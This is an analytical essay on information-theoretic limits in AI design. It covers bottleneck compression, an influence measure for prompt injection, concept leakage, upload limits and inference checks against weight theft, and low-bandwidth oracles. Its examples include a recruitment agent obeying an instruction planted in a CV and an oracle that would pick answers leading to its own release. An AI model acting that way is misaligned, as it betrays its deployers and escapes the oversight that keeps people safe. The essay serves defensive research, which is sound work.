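Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in a noisy version of the 2017 network, which compressed and reached 97% test accuracy. When they retrained it with a constraint that keeps the weights from growing large, the compression disappeared, apart from small fluctuations at the start, and accuracy was 98%. In the unconstrained network, test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes while two of the layers were still compressing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression prevents overfitting.

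They also show that the binned figure for a deterministic network tracks clustering, so the 2017 experiment measured a real property of the networks, but not a loss of information. The difference matters when another component reads the layer. If two patients' pictures give danger scores of 0.9991 and 0.9993, coarse binning puts both scores in the same bin, but a planner that reads 32-bit numbers can still tell them apart.

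Accurate measurement took a lot of computation even for these small networks. Their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of at most about 0.8 nats, but they used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result. For a deterministic image classifier, they tried two bins per neuron. The measured information stayed close to 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training because almost every one of the 10,000 test images produced a unique pattern of bins.

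### Where the question stands in 2026

Another solution is to use networks whose neurons can take only a few values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen studied such networks, and also confirmed that different ways of binning ordinary networks can support or contradict the 2017 claims. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), the output layer was the only one where they consistently saw compression, and a 2021 review by Bernhard Geiger concluded that compression was more likely to be absent than present. However, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

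In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) measured layers whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Such a layer's information about the input is finite and equals the entropy of its pattern of zeros and ones, which they estimated by counting how often each pattern occurred.

Estimating entropy by counting activation patterns works only for narrow layers. Ten binary neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, which 10,000 test images can cover reasonably well. Twenty neurons have about a million, and with 10,000 images the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, even if the true entropy is 20 bits. In a trial with 1,000 random samples, the estimates began to fall below the true entropy at about seven neurons. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore drew conclusions only about layers narrow enough to measure, and they point out that many earlier studies did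 not limit themselves in this way.

Researchers trained 375 networks on four datasets. In a large majority of experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. One network for handwritten digits finished only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which suggests that its last layers used roughly one pattern per digit. This loss of information, called compression, is therefore common in networks where researchers can measure it properly. But networks with more compressed layers did not consistently do better on new data. The relationship changed with the task, architecture and regularisation (the penalty on large weights).

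In the training runs they show in detail, the information was highest after the first pass, with no initial rise. They suggest that randomly initialised binary neurons produce varied patterns from the start, whereas ordinary neurons start with small outputs that fill only a few bins. If so, the binning may also have produced part of the "fitting" in the original plots.

This leaves little reason to expect ordinary training to make a safe bottleneck on its own.

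### Geometric information flow

With language models, the concern is often a single piece of untrusted text that an agent reads, such as a job application, a web page or an email from a stranger. The text may contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted to take control of the agent. Any word the model reads can influence any word it later writes, so a system that marks everything the untrusted text might have influenced soon marks nearly everything.

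Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, propose measuring how strongly each piece of text influences each word instead. The name stands for geometric information flow. The method asks how much the model's next token would reveal about a small random disturbance of the text:

1. Choose a span of the input and one token that the model is about to write. Inside the model, each input token is a list of numbers called its embedding.
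2. Imagine adding Gaussian noise of variance τ to every number in the span's embeddings. The target quantity is the mutual information between this noise and the next token.
3. Approximate the model by a straight line around the actual text. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's final hidden state, a small disturbance u changes that state by about Ju. The output layer W turns this into a change of about WJu in the scores that determine the next token's probabilities.
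4. Work out how visible the change is. If p is the list of next-token probabilities, let F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The disturbed probabilities then diverge from the original ones by about ½uᵀMu nats, where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.
5. Replace the model with a Gaussian channel that has the same divergence for every disturbance. Its output is F^½WJu plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the information it carries is

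½ log det(I + τM).

Suppose the model chooses between only two tokens, "stop" and "go", and the span is a single number. Increasing that number by 1 changes the difference between the two tokens' scores by 4. If both tokens have a probability of 50%, M is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4. With τ = 0.01, the formula gives ½ log₂ 1.04 = 0.028 bits, which is close to the true mutual information of 0.027 bits.

### What the theorem covers

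Štorek and colleagues prove that for a fixed prompt, span and output position,

I(noise; next token) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The theorem assumes that, close to the original text, the linear approximation of the hidden state is off by at most a constant times the square of the disturbance's size. The proof is machine-checked in Lean. But the theorem does not bound o(τ) at any particular τ, so it does not give a limit in bits for a disturbance of a given size.

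The two-token model shows that this can matter. If the probability of "stop" is 99.9%, M is only 0.999 × 0.001 × 16 = 0.016, and the formula gives 0.011 bits for τ = 1. The true figure is 0.19 bits, about 17 times as much, because a large disturbance can push the model well away from the point where it was almost certain. The formula can also be too high: with both tokens at 50% and τ = 1, it gives 1.16 bits, although a choice between two tokens cannot carry more than 1 bit.

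The paper's main example is a recruitment agent instructed to recommend only candidates with five years of Python and machine learning experience. An applicant with two years of JavaScript plants an instruction in his CV to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. The reported flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the planted instruction, 27 bits from the agent's real instructions and 16 bits from the remaining text.

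These figures must cover more than one token, since 82 bits would need at least five at the limit of 15 to 17 bits per token mentioned earlier, which is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The definition covers only one token at a time, and the paper doesn't state how the scores were combined or which τ was used. If the scores were added along the recommendation, the sum is not necessarily the mutual information for the whole text. The chain rule averages each token's contribution over everything the model might have written before it, whereas these scores follow only the text it did write. The figures are safest to read as a comparison. By this measure, the planted instruction influenced the recommendation about three times as much as the real ones did.

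### Finding the influential text

The working system only needs to rank the input tokens. Computing M in full would take thousands of passes through a large model for each output token, so Štorek and colleagues estimate the sum of M's diagonal entries from a few random disturbances. This sum times τ/2 is an upper bound on the value from the determinant formula. In a check on 150 output tokens, even the roughest estimate ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did (a rank correlation of 0.957), although its scores were often far off.

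They tested the rankings on agents built from six open-weight models. AgentDojo and MSB are benchmarks of prompt injection, and AgentDAM tests whether agents reveal private information. For each action, they took the 50 most influential input tokens and counted how many belonged to the planted or private text. The table shows how often a run in which the agent broke the rules scored higher than one in which it didn't, where 0.5 is chance:

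| Benchmark | GIF | Plain gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly beats the attention method, which ranks text by the weight the model's attention layers give it. But the plain gradient, which measures only how the span affects the score of the token the model wrote, does almost as well as GIF. The tests are therefore good evidence that derivatives can find influential text, but much weaker evidence that the figures in bits are accurate.

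Štorek and colleagues used the ranking to give a second language model the one to three most influential spans, then asked it whether to allow the agent's action. It performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as it did with the agent's whole record. With one span, it needed 27–37% as many tokens as with the whole record on the two injection benchmarks. With three spans, Qwen 3 8B matched the much larger GPT-5.5 on those benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost.

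Calculating the scores with a different model, one of 0.6 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, changed the results by less than one percentage point. The method takes little compute with the smaller model, but the theorem applies only to the model whose derivatives go into M, so a score from the small model does not give a bound for the large one.

A low score also fails to certify safety for a more basic reason. An attacker rewrites the text rather than adding small random noise to its embeddings, and the new words may have embeddings far from the old ones and a completely different effect on the model. A low score for this applicant's CV is therefore weak evidence of what the next applicant could achieve by writing something else in the same place.

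The score can also mislead when an agent copies text with near certainty. If an agent copies an email address from a web page and is almost sure of every character, F and the score are both close to zero, even though a different address on the page would have changed the output. The ranking of spans can still be correct, because every span's score for a given token uses the same F. In one AgentDojo run, the planted text accounted for 31% of the measured flow into the address an agent was about to write to. The benchmark had counted this attack as a failure because the agent sent the wrong message, although the message went to the attacker's address.

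### From a summarising model to an answering model

When one language model writes a summary for another, the designer usually wants more information to reach the second model. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a small model summarizes long documents and a larger model answers questions from the summaries. The goal was to choose the small model without testing every pair.

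The estimate compares the probability that a model would write each summary from its own source document with the average probability over N documents. It has the same form as the lower bound of Poole and colleagues, including the ceiling of log N, and it needs no extra training because language models already provide the probabilities. One dataset consists of medical records for 20 invented patients, so the estimate could not exceed 4.3 bits, however detailed the summaries were.

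The estimates reached the ceiling with the largest models of two families on the medical records, and already with 3-billion-parameter models on a set of company reports. He and colleagues saw this mainly where the documents differed greatly from one another. That makes sense, since a summary needs only a few distinctive details to show which document it came from. Once it includes those, any further information in it can't raise the estimate.

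This affects one of the main results. A summariser with 7 billion parameters passed on 5.5 times as many bits per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its summaries were 4.6 times shorter. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that the measured total rose by only about 20%. Most of the gain in bits per token therefore came from shorter summaries, although the ceiling may have hidden some further gain.

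Bits per token was still a good guide to the system's performance, correlating at −0.84 with perplexity (lower perplexity is better). On the medical questions, enlarging the summariser from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, whereas enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%.

The estimate does not measure whether a summary is correct. A summary that names the right patient but the wrong dose can still identify its source perfectly, and so get the highest possible score. He and colleagues found that among the summarisers' errors, 36% were summaries with a wrong answer, 33% had no answer, and 30% left out necessary details.

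## Whether a message carries only what its labels say

Counting the bits in a message doesn't show what those bits are about. A summary can carry many bits about a patient and still give the wrong dose. Designers often deal with this by giving each field a name, such as "wet floor" or "person ahead", and an engineer then reads the log as if each field held only what its name implies. But training rewards the sender for passing anything that helps the receiver, and a field with spare capacity can carry other information too.

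Concept bottleneck models are a good test case because researchers can compare each field with the true value of its label. The concept encoder (the sender) scores a picture on a list of human-named concepts, such as "black wings". The label predictor (the receiver) uses the scores to choose a final label, such as the species. Users can read the scores and intervene, which means replacing a wrong score with the right value and rerunning the label predictor. The design also extends beyond pictures. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which a language model answers fixed questions, for example about an agent's next action, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

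### How a wing score can reveal a species

Suppose a classifier has to recognise four equally common birds, and its only concept is "black wings":

| Bird | Black wings? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | 0.83 |
| Blackbird | Yes | 0.79 |
| Swan | No | 0.21 |
| White dove | No | 0.17 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept always leaves two candidate birds, so a label predictor using only the concept would be right half the time. But this one uses the score itself, and can learn that a score above 0.81 means a crow and one between 0.5 and 0.81 means a blackbird. It then names all four birds correctly. An engineer who sees 0.83 in the log would probably read it as slightly more confidence about the wings.

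Training makes this worthwhile. In joint training, both parts learn together from a single loss:

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If the encoder gave both black-winged birds a score of 0.81, its concept loss on them would be 0.2107 nats. With 0.83 and 0.79, the average is 0.2110. The leak therefore adds 0.0003 nats to the concept loss and removes about 0.69 nats from the task loss, so it pays for any λ below about 2,300. In practice λ can't go nearly that high. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that training often went wrong above about 10.

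Leakage can also occur in sequential training, where the encoder learns the concepts first and the label predictor then learns from its scores. Training doesn't reward the encoder for revealing the species, but blackbirds may still get lower scores because their wings look browner, and the label predictor can exploit the difference. Independent training avoids this by training the label predictor on the true concept values, so it never learns to associate a score such as 0.79 with a particular species.

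The format of the scores also matters:

| Format | What the label predictor receives for each concept |
|---|---|
| Hard | Yes or no |
| Soft | A probability between 0 and 1 |
| Logit | A number of any size |
| Embedding | A list of numbers, for example 16 |

Concept embedding models use the last format. For each concept, they compute two vectors from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass on a mixture weighted by the concept's probability. When a user corrects the concept, only the mixing weights change. Both vectors still come from the picture, so any other information they contain about the picture can remain after the correction.

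Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts leak. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by construction. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which hard concepts leaked too, though less than soft ones. I think most of the difference comes from how the label predictor is trained. 112 yes-or-no answers can carry up to 112 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits. If the encoder makes different mistakes on different species, the mistakes carry information about the species. A label predictor trained on true concepts has not learned this pattern of mistakes, but one trained on the encoder's answers could learn and use it.

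### Two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues define concept-task leakage as the extra information that a score carries about the label, compared with the true concept:

CTL = max(0, [I(score; label) − I(concept; label)] / H(label)).

For the four birds, the label has an entropy of 2 bits. The true wing colour gives 1 bit of information about the label and the score gives 2, so the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A model's overall leakage is the average over its concepts.

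Interconcept leakage compares two scores, i and j, with each other:

ICL = max(0, I(scoreᵢ; scoreⱼ) / √[H(scoreᵢ) H(scoreⱼ)] − I(conceptᵢ; conceptⱼ) / √[H(conceptᵢ) H(conceptⱼ)]).

Suppose the designer adds the concept "large", which is true of crows and swans. Size and wing colour are independent here, so the second fraction is zero. If the size score takes only two values and the wing score still takes four, the wing score reveals the size completely. The two scores share 1 bit, and the leakage is 1/√(2 × 1) ≈ 0.71. This redundancy can help the model, because the label predictor can still identify the bird when the size score is wrong. But a user who corrects the wing score would also erase the information it carries about size.

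Both formulas can miss a leak that is spread over several scores. If the encoder split the earlier two-bit cipher across two scores, hiding one bit in the last digits of each, both formulas would give zero.

Makonnen and colleagues use a measure that covers all the scores at once:

I(label; scores | concepts) = H(label | concepts) − H(label | scores, concepts).

This measure would count the cipher's secret as 1 bit if the secret were part of the label. Estimating it involves training two classifiers, one to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and scores together. The difference between their average losses is the estimated leakage. A weak classifier can therefore miss a leak. For example, a classifier that rounds the wing scores to one decimal place turns both 0.83 and 0.79 into 0.8 and finds no leakage.

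Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data with 30 levels of planted leakage. The estimates generally fell as the planted leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. With a random forest, the estimates were often negative, which true leakage cannot be, and sometimes hardly changed with the planted leakage. The estimates followed the planted leakage more closely with 2,500 input features than with 500, and they were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Leakage estimates from different datasets or classifiers are therefore hard to compare.

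Dimension causes a more basic problem for concept embeddings. Parisini and colleagues use the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG, whose bias depends on the dimension of its inputs. Their formula would subtract the estimate for a single yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a whole vector, and the two biases would not cancel. For embeddings they therefore drop the subtraction and compare vectors only with vectors. The result can rank embedding models, but no particular value indicates zero leakage.

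### What leakage does to trained models

High concept and task accuracy do not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared a soft model, with 99.3% concept accuracy and 99.0% task accuracy, to a logit model with 99.5% and 99.1%. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. The soft model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the logit model did 30 percentage points worse. In another comparison, two soft models detected the concepts perfectly, but one lost 67 points in the same test.

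Across eight versions of their datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage, but never to zero. Leakage was higher with an incomplete list of concepts in 14 of 15 comparisons, and with a label predictor too simple for the task in 7 of 9. The incomplete list matters most to a designer because few real tasks come with a complete one.

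In embedding models, by contrast, each vector carried more information about its own concept as the weight on the concepts rose, but also more about the other concepts. In earlier experiments on bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts had left the task accuracy of these models almost unchanged, so their accuracy probably depended little on the information the labels describe.

### Adding the missing bottleneck

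*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the name "concept bottleneck" is misleading, because training requires each score to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. A score could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

Their remedy is to apply the penalty of the conditional entropy bottleneck to each score, with the concept as the target: I(score; picture | concept). They bound it from above with a variational rate term whose reference distribution depends on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder's output gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference is centred at 3 for "yes" and at −3 for "no". The penalty for a "yes" is then

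½ (output − 3)² nats.

If the outputs are 3.2 for a crow and 2.8 for a blackbird, the penalty is 0.02 nats for each, so the noisy score carries at most 0.03 bits about which of the two birds it describes.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by choosing properties that were missing from the concept list but related to the task. They estimated what share of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed, beyond what the concepts already did:

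| Dataset | Leakage, standard model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard model | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

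Concept accuracy fell by at most half a point. Task accuracy on the simple objects collapsed, as it should if the message carries only the listed concepts, because those concepts provide little information about the label. On CIFAR-10 the penalty hardly reduced the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult with varied pictures.

Standard models also leaked information that the task didn't need. On Shapes3D, their scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which has no bearing on the label. Even the weakest penalty reduced this to zero. Similarly, the hospital cart's vision network might pass on details of a patient's face even if training didn't reward it for doing so.

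A low leakage figure can be misleading. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was 2.5% and task accuracy was 100%. The task was to name the object's shape, which the concepts barely reveal, so the message must have carried almost complete information about the shape. The leakage figure does not include this information because it covers only floor colour and wall colour, the two properties chosen for the test.

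Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, train against the concept-task leakage score itself. They report the best trade-off between task accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the methods they compared. To make the score trainable, they estimate probabilities by blurring each sample with a Gaussian, whose width is

1.06 × standard deviation of the scores × N^(−1/5)

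for N samples. For the four birds and 256 samples, the width is 0.11, nearly three times the gap between 0.83 and 0.79. The estimate of the wing score's information about the species would be about 1.05 bits instead of 2, and its leakage would be about 0.02 instead of 0.5. The encoder could therefore keep this leak at almost no cost. An auditor should measure the trained model with a different estimator.

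### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. He accepts that leakage can do harm, but real concept lists are almost always incomplete, and a model that sees only the listed concepts can't use anything missing from them. If the list omits "scales", for example, the model will struggle to recognise reptiles. Most users want accurate predictions, so he would let the missing information through and control where it goes.

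He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part that holds the concept and a remainder, and two conditions hold. The remainders together must supply what the concept list lacks:

I(label; remainders | concepts) ≈ I(label; picture | concepts).

Each concept part must also add as much information about the label, given the rest of the message, as the true concept adds given the other concepts. In the bird example, the message could have one field for wing colour and a separate, unlabelled number for size. If a user changes a crow's wings from black to white, the size stays the same and the label predictor should output "swan". If a single score encoded both wing colour and size, changing it would erase the size.

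Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss, computed after setting every concept to its true value, which trains the model to remain accurate when somebody corrects its concepts. He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model, which also passed 500 unlabelled numbers to the label predictor, named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid gained more from corrections.

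He then checked whether the hybrid used the concepts in the same way as the non-leaky model. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 entries. Two non-leaky models with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, but adding the extra loss restored the response in the models he tried. He concludes that nobody has shown, by the measures researchers use in practice, that leakage makes a well-trained model less interpretable.

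This is a strong case for leakage if the user mainly wants accurate answers that improve with corrections, but a weaker one if the user wants to know why the model gave an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete. I disagree. An incomplete list leaves the bird's true species unexplained, but anyone can recompute the non-leaky model's answer from its 22 logged scores, even when that answer is wrong. The hybrid's answer also depends on 500 unlabelled numbers. Given the gap in accuracy, the two models must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs.

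### A near-zero score from a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark in which models classify pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". Because they wrote the rule that determines the type, they know which body parts matter. In one experiment, the concept list covered only six of the ten types of foot, and 40% of the test robots had feet of the other four types. They measured leakage in one training run of each model:

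| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

By these figures, the energy-based model has almost no leakage, because its answer doesn't pass through its concept scores. Until a user intervenes, it predicts the robot's type directly from the picture. A leakage score on the message therefore doesn't measure information that flows around the message, and a designer who used these figures to choose the most readable model would choose the one that doesn't use its labels.

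The embedding model shows that a message can also carry information that the receiver doesn't use. The concept list had no entry for the feet of the unfamiliar robots, but a probe trained on those robots predicted their foot shape from the embeddings with 99% accuracy. The label predictor, which wasn't trained on such feet, made little use of this information. Leakage gave the embedding model an advantage before corrections, with 85.8% accuracy compared with 77.6% for the standard model. With every concept corrected, however, neither beat an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%. These results support the claim that leakage can raise accuracy, but not that it reliably makes up for missing concepts.

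### Tests that change a concept

The disagreement is partly about what users need, but experiments could settle whether a given model's scores carry only what their labels describe. Skirzyński and colleagues test this by rounding some of a model's scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer about any concept, so it shouldn't change the final answer. In the bird example, 0.83 and 0.79 would both become 1, and the label predictor would classify every black-winged bird as a crow, which would reveal the leak.

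When an image-and-text model had labelled the concepts automatically, replacing the standard design's concept values with its own answers lowered its accuracy by 11.3 points on the robots that received the intervention. Supplying the true values instead lowered it by 14.7 points, so most of the damage seems to come from erasing hidden information. With the correct concepts and human-quality labels, the model's own answers did not lower accuracy, and the true values raised it by 25.4 points. The problem also appeared in a single run on real photographs of 25 bird species, where correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with automatic labels from 84.8% to 44.5%.

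This test can miss information that an intervention leaves in place, such as the contents of an embedding or the hybrid's 500 numbers. A tester could look for it by keeping every concept answer fixed and swapping the picture for another with the same concepts. If the final answer changes, something outside the labels caused it. The tester should also reverse one concept at a time and check that the answer changes as the label implies. This check requires a known rule, which the robot benchmark provides.

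A model could pass the reversal test and fail the swap test, and I expect a well-trained hybrid to do so. Its labels would then be reliable for correcting the model, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues, but the log would still omit part of the reason for each answer.

Tests cover only the pictures somebody tries, so the designer also needs to count the bits that every path from the picture to the label predictor can carry. Twenty-two yes-or-no answers can carry at most 22 bits. Adding 500 numbers at 32 bits each raises the limit to 16,022 bits, but the labels describe only 22 of them. For the energy-based model, the count would have to include the whole picture.

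## Whether a limit in bits limits harm

A designer who has counted every path into the receiver knows how many bits can reach it. That limit prevents a harm only if the harm takes more bits than the channel allows. Stealing a large language model takes trillions of bits, but one wrong symbol is enough to wreck the cart at the top of the stairs.

### Harm that takes many bits

Thieves who break into a server that runs a language model usually want its weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping how much data can leave such servers. If the cap is 100 gigabytes a day, even an intruder with full control of the server cannot take more than that. Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues in *Defending against model weight exfiltration*.

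The cap has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post from 2026, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. A cap alone would therefore delay a thief by about a day. Compressing the answers before sending them allows a tighter cap. In the post's tests, language models fine-tuned for particular topics compressed conversations to 9% of their original size, which would increase the delay to about eleven days.

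An intruder could still hide the weights inside ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, limit this by checking the answers on a second server. A language model picks each token with a random draw, which a server that knows the random seed can repeat. Honest servers then disagree only because of small differences in computer arithmetic, so an intruder who changes many tokens can be detected. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left an intruder less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. For a one-terabyte model, that would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days, by which time the weights may have lost much of their value.

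A limit in bits works best here, because the harm depends on how much information gets out. The same limit does not protect a small secret. A terabyte in 200 days is 5 gigabytes a day, or about 463,000 bits a second, so a 256-bit encryption key could leak in less than a thousandth of a second.

### A short list of answers

Other proponents would contain an AI far cleverer than its users by limiting how many bits it can output. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that at least one possible answer would lead somebody to release the oracle, and that the oracle would give that answer if it could. Their low-bandwidth oracle therefore has to choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. In the extreme case, it answers yes or no to a single question.

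When nobody can vet every answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The limit in bits then substitutes for vetting, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

A short list can still be useful. Suppose the users ask which of 1,024 companies' shares will do best next week. The answer takes 10 bits, and the oracle's reward is

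(number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. But investors who hear the answer may buy the shares and make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

They also require the oracle's reward to depend on only one answer at a time. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but need a 10-bit answer and ask two oracles for half each. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

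*Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, points out the drawback that users cannot hold a long conversation to clarify what they mean. Even so, a few bits can help a capable receiver a lot. In one experiment from the post on text compression, the small model Claude Haiku attempted a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions and then revised its answer. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of that gain came from asking the questions rather than from Opus's answers.

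### What a bit is worth to a controller

A designer could also limit the information a dangerous AI receives. Shovelain and McKernon argue in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* that an agent needs to know its surroundings to act on them effectively. If escaping requires some minimum amount of information and the AI always has less, it cannot escape, however intelligent it is. They acknowledge that keeping the AI below that minimum is hard, since even a low-resolution camera might pick up vibrations from nearby voices.

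Their argument relies on a theorem that Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. A controller tries to bring a system into a known state, which means reducing its entropy. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller looks first. The most entropy that each can remove satisfies

closed-loop reduction ≤ open-loop reduction + I(system; controller).

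For example, suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a button flips it. Pressing the button without looking leaves the lamp's entropy at 1 bit. Somebody who looks first can make sure the lamp ends up off, so 1 bit of observation removes 1 bit of entropy.

The proof treats the system X and everything else that takes part, B, as a closed whole with constant total entropy. If primes mark the state after the action, then

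H(X) − H(X′) = H(B′) − H(B) − I(X′; B′) + I(X; B).

The last term is zero for an open-loop controller, so observing the system before acting can add at most I(X; B). This equals the information the controller has gathered, because the rest of B starts out independent of the system.

One bit can still make a large difference in a particular case. Suppose a panel has 100 lamps, each on or off at random, and a hidden lever that is equally likely to be up or down. Button A turns every lamp off if the lever is up and scrambles them if it is down. Button B turns every lamp off if the lever is down and scrambles them if it is up. Pressing either button without knowing the lever's position removes 50 bits of entropy. Someone who first learns the position, which is 1 bit of information, can remove all 100 bits.

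This is consistent with the theorem because *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the open-loop term as the largest reduction from any starting distribution. Here that is 100 bits, which button A achieves if the lever is always up. In the actual situation, one bit of information can therefore improve on acting blindly by far more than one bit.

The researcher John Wentworth had raised a similar objection, using the example of a short password that unlocks a long message. Shovelain and McKernon reply that the password helps only by giving access to more information, which their box would also limit. The lamp example shows that this reply is incomplete, since pressing the right button requires no further information and the machinery behind the button produces most of the effect.

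Reducing entropy is also different from doing harm. A cart that drives straight ahead without using any information about its surroundings can still fall down the stairs. The theorem covers a single action, but later work has extended it. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for repeated actions, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with an extension to convex cost functions. A cost function can describe damage more directly than entropy, but the designer still has to specify it.

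A limit in bits matters more when the harm requires one specific outcome out of many. Suppose a prankster wants the cart to enter one particular room out of 256, and the cart would otherwise pick a room at random. Without any information about the target, the cart has a 1 in 256 chance of entering that room. A 3-bit message can raise this chance to at most 8 in 256.

### A bound on what a hostile sender can add

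The same multiplication works for any kind of harm. Suppose the receiver gets one of K possible messages, and that it does harm with probability ε when all K are equally likely. Let h(m) be the probability of harm after message m. Then

ε = (1/K) Σ h(m), so Σ h(m) = Kε.

No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed Kε. A hostile sender who knows everything about the receiver can do no better than send the worst message every time. Therefore

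chance of harm ≤ Kε.

This has the same form as the earlier bound on guessing a secret. If ε is one in a million, the limits are:

| Bits in the message | Possible messages | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.10% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No limit below 100% |

The bound also covers a sender who sees the situation and chooses the worst message for it. In each situation, that message cannot do more harm than all K messages added together. Averaged over situations, the sum is again Kε.

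Three premises are essential. First, the sender must have no other way to influence the receiver. Second, the receiver and its mix of situations must be the same in use as in the tests that measured ε. A sender who can lure the cart to the stairs changes the mix. Third, the tests must send every message equally often. If they use ordinary traffic and one symbol appears once in 1,000 messages, that symbol could cause harm every time and still add only 0.001 to the average, so its multiplier is 1,000 instead of 8.

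Suppose the cart is at the top of the stairs in one test out of 1,000, and two of its eight symbols, "clear path" and "open door", would send it over the edge there. If nothing else causes harm, ε is 0.001 × 2/8 = 0.025%, and the bound is 0.2%. The true worst case is 0.1%, which occurs when the sender always sends "clear path" at the stairs.

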